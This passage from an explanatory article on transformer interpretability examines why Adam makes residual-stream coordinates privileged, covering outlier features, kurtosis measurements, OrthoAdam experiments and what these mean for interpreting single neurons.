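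The effect is small. A coordinate with a correlation of 0.27 explains about 7 per cent of its partner's variance, and one with a correlation of 0.25 explains about 6 per cent. More than nine tenths of the matching score remains after a random rotation, so most of the agreement between two models' coordinates is not specific to those coordinates. Even random axes score fairly well because each target coordinate is matched with the best of hundreds of candidates, many of which reflect broad patterns that all the models share.

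Measurements during training make a purely architectural explanation unlikely. De Varda and colleagues compared pairs of same-size Pythia models at 29 points in training, for five sizes from 14 to 410 million weights. Before training, the native axes scored on average 0.003 higher than random ones, which is not distinguishable from zero. By the last step, the difference had grown to 0.014, ranging from 0.009 to 0.017 across the five sizes. Most of the growth came after about 60 billion tokens, and the difference was still growing when training ended.

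The near-zero difference at the start also shows that the two models in each pair had different starting weights. Identical starting weights would have matched perfectly in the native axes and much worse after rotation. These pairs therefore do not have the seed error that Tang and colleagues found in some Pythia models.

In the larger models, the advantage of the native axes slowly increased while the matching score peaked between steps 500 and 2,000, then fell and only partly recovered, so growing similarity alone does not explain the increase.

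### Why the training algorithm can favour some coordinates

The stream's axes have no special role in the network's function, so something in training must favour them. The main suspect is Adam. For each weight i, it keeps a running average m_i of the gradient and a running average v_i of the squared gradient, and changes the weight by

−ηm_i / (√v_i + ε),

where η is the step size and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Because of the division, weights with small gradients move about as far as weights with large ones.

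Suppose the first gradient for two weights is (3, 1). Plain gradient descent takes the same step, proportional to −(3, 1), however we rotate the coordinates. Adam's first step is −η(1, 1), since dividing each gradient by its own size leaves only its sign. If we store the same weights in coordinates rotated by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes (1.41, 2.83), and Adam again takes the step −η(1, 1). In the original coordinates, that step is −η(1.41, 0), so it changes only the first weight, whereas Adam's step without the rotation changes both equally.

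Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, worked out which algorithms depend on the coordinates in this way. He considered pairs of matrices that affect the output only through their product, such as the query and key matrices of an attention head. Let G be the gradient of one of these matrices, with one column for each shared axis. A rule that uses only the current gradient treats all rotations of these axes alike exactly when its update has the form

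H(GGᵀ)G,

where H can be any matrix that depends only on GGᵀ. A rotation Q turns G into GQ and leaves GGᵀ unchanged, so the update simply becomes H(GGᵀ)GQ. Gradient descent meets the condition, and so does an idealised form of Muon, a newer algorithm that sets all nonzero singular values of the update to 1. A rule that applies the same nonlinear function to every entry of G does not. With separate arguments for algorithms that keep running averages, Singh showed that momentum preserves the symmetry and that Adam breaks it.

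He also demonstrated this with twin networks, two small transformers that learned to add numbers modulo 47. The twins computed the same function at the start, but one had randomly rotated axes inside each attention head. Both were trained on the same data in the same order. Under SGD they remained equivalent, apart from rounding errors. Under Adam their outputs diverged at the first step, and by the end of training the products of their query and key matrices differed by 56 per cent.

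*An Isometric Stochastic Optimizer* (2023) describes the same difference between SGD and Adam for the whole residual stream. If two networks differ only by a rotation of the stream and train on the same data in the same order, their outputs stay identical at every step under SGD but not under Adam.

Adam may even benefit from the native coordinates. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues, 2024) found that Adam trains transformers less well under random rotations of the weight space, though some structured rotations did no harm or even helped.

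### The search for the cause of outlier coordinates

Dependence on coordinates does not show that the stream's axes become special in practice. The first evidence that they do came from Tim Dettmers, who found that in large transformers, a few coordinates of the stream reach values up to 20 times larger than any others. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah of the AI company Anthropic investigated why this happens. Without a privileged basis, a large feature should be spread over many coordinates, not concentrated in a few.

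Their model had 200 million weights and a stream of 1,280 dimensions, of which 20 to 60 typically contained outliers in a given layer. To measure the effect without choosing a cutoff, they computed the kurtosis of each activation vector, treating its coordinates as a sample of numbers:

average of (xᵢ − μ)⁴ / (average of (xᵢ − μ)²)².

Here μ is the mean of the coordinates. The kurtosis is 3 for normally distributed numbers and rises when a few values are far larger than the rest. Features that point in random directions should give a value near 3. The model's activations had a far higher kurtosis, but randomly rotating them brought it almost exactly to 3.

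Elhage and colleagues then ruled out possible causes of the outliers. LayerNorm depends slightly on the coordinates, so they replaced it with a version that doesn't, but the outliers remained. Rounding errors could also favour certain axes, but rotating the finished model barely changed its loss.

They also trained two models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. In one, every layer used the same rotation. This is mathematically the same as ordinary training with the stream written in other coordinates, and the outliers appeared in the coordinates the layers computed in, not in those of the stream. In the other, each read from the stream and each write to it had its own rotation. The stream had a kurtosis of about 3, and only small traces of outliers appeared inside the layers. Both models performed as well as the original.

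The stream's special coordinates therefore seem to be an unnecessary side effect of training. This is the opposite of what Brown and colleagues found for layers with an activation function. Elhage and colleagues suspected that Adam was the cause, but they had not tested another optimizer, so they considered the question open.

In *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus (2024) compared Adam with SGD plus momentum on a 12-million-weight model trained on short children's stories. With Adam, the kurtosis rose to more than 100 above 3, the value for a normal distribution. With SGD, it stayed at about 3, although training took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

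Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, tested a larger model with 130 million weights. They built OrthoAdam, a variant of Adam that rotates the gradients with fixed random matrices, calculates Adam's step in the rotated coordinates and rotates the step back. In the table, "gains" are the learned scale factors of the normalisation step. The modified softmax lets an attention head give little attention to every token, whereas in the standard version the head's attention must add up to 1.

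| Training algorithm | Gains | Softmax | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | One shared | Modified | 140 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | One shared | Modified | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum | One shared | Modified | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD | One shared | Modified | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | One shared | Modified | 3.0 | 26.8 |
| OrthoAdam | One per coordinate | Modified | 380.9 | 26.7 |
| OrthoAdam | One shared | Standard | 323.0 | 27.3 |

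The two SGD models trained for eight times as many steps as the others. OrthoAdam is the most informative case, because it removes the outliers while keeping almost all of Adam's speed and accuracy. The outliers are therefore caused by the coordinate system Adam works in, not by how well or how long the model trains.

The last two rows show that Adam is not the only possible source of the outliers. Separate gains, which treat each coordinate differently, brought the outliers back even when Adam's coordinates did not contribute. Elhage and colleagues had found that Adam produces outliers without separate gains.

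The effect of the standard softmax is harder to explain, since it acts on attention scores and not on the stream's coordinates. In a longer run with OrthoAdam and standard softmax, the kurtosis was 446 at the first token but only 20 at the others. Kaul and colleagues show that heads with no useful computation to perform direct their attention to the first token. It remains unclear why this would produce extreme values in particular coordinates.

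The outliers make a model harder to compress. Storing each weight in only four bits raised the perplexity of an ordinary model with 1.4 billion weights from 13.4 to about 3,578. For a model trained with OrthoAdam and the modified softmax, perplexity rose from 13.3 to 13.6.

### From special coordinates to shared ones

Adam can explain why a model has special coordinates, but not why two models would use them for similar things. As Singh notes, Adam treats all orderings and sign changes of the coordinates alike. It therefore assigns no coordinate a particular role, so agreement between runs must come from the data and the task.

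*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) offers a theory of such agreement, based on the idea that hard tasks have few good solutions, so networks that solve them are likely to be similar. According to de Varda and colleagues, the theory predicts agreement between single neurons when an activation function acts on each neuron separately. The prediction covers MLP neurons but not the coordinates of the residual stream.

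De Varda and colleagues suggest a connection between the two but have not tested it. Adam scales the updates of each MLP output weight separately, and these weights determine how much each neuron contributes to each coordinate of the stream. If a coordinate receives most of its input from a few neurons, it will respond to similar things as they do. If those neurons recur in other models, so will the coordinate. Robinson (2025), in *What governs emergence brain like specialized neurons*, also concludes that whether neurons resembling specialised ones in the brain emerge depends on properties of training and not strictly on the architecture.

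A direct test would apply the matching score of de Varda and colleagues to pairs of models trained with SGD or OrthoAdam. Existing experiments with these algorithms measured outliers within single models, but a model without outliers can still share coordinates with another. If Adam causes both the outliers and the advantage of the native axes, both should disappear in models trained with these algorithms.

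Newer training algorithms could provide another test. Gong and colleagues show that simplified versions of Muon and a related method, SOAP, amount to Adam-like steps in coordinates determined by the gradient. The stream coordinates might therefore be less special in models trained this way. But developers often still use Adam for the embeddings, which write to the stream, and the output matrix, which reads from it, so some preference for the native axes could remain.

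### What follows for reading single neurons

The case for studying single neurons is strongest where an activation function acts on each neuron separately, as in convolutional layers and MLPs. The network depends on those axes, so each neuron is a real component of that network. De Varda and colleagues cite work by Arora and co-authors in which circuits traced through MLP neurons were as sparse as circuits built from the features of sparse autoencoders, which are a popular tool for finding meaningful directions. But an explanation of one neuron may not apply to another training run, since most neurons have no close counterpart there.

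Residual stream coordinates deserve less trust. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) saw little reason to expect features to line up with them. The results of de Varda and colleagues soften this view. On average, a coordinate is slightly more informative than a random direction, but it may still respond to several unrelated things, and other directions capture most properties better.

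Methods that use only distances between activations, by contrast, find structure in any orientation but cannot detect agreement between axes. In the larger Pythia models, a distance-based measure of similarity between two runs increased throughout training, even while the matching score between their coordinates fell.

A researcher who finds a residual stream coordinate that tracks sentiment should repeat the search after randomly rotating the activations. The best of hundreds of random axes will often track sentiment fairly well by chance, so only the native coordinate's margin over the best rotated axis is evidence that it is special.
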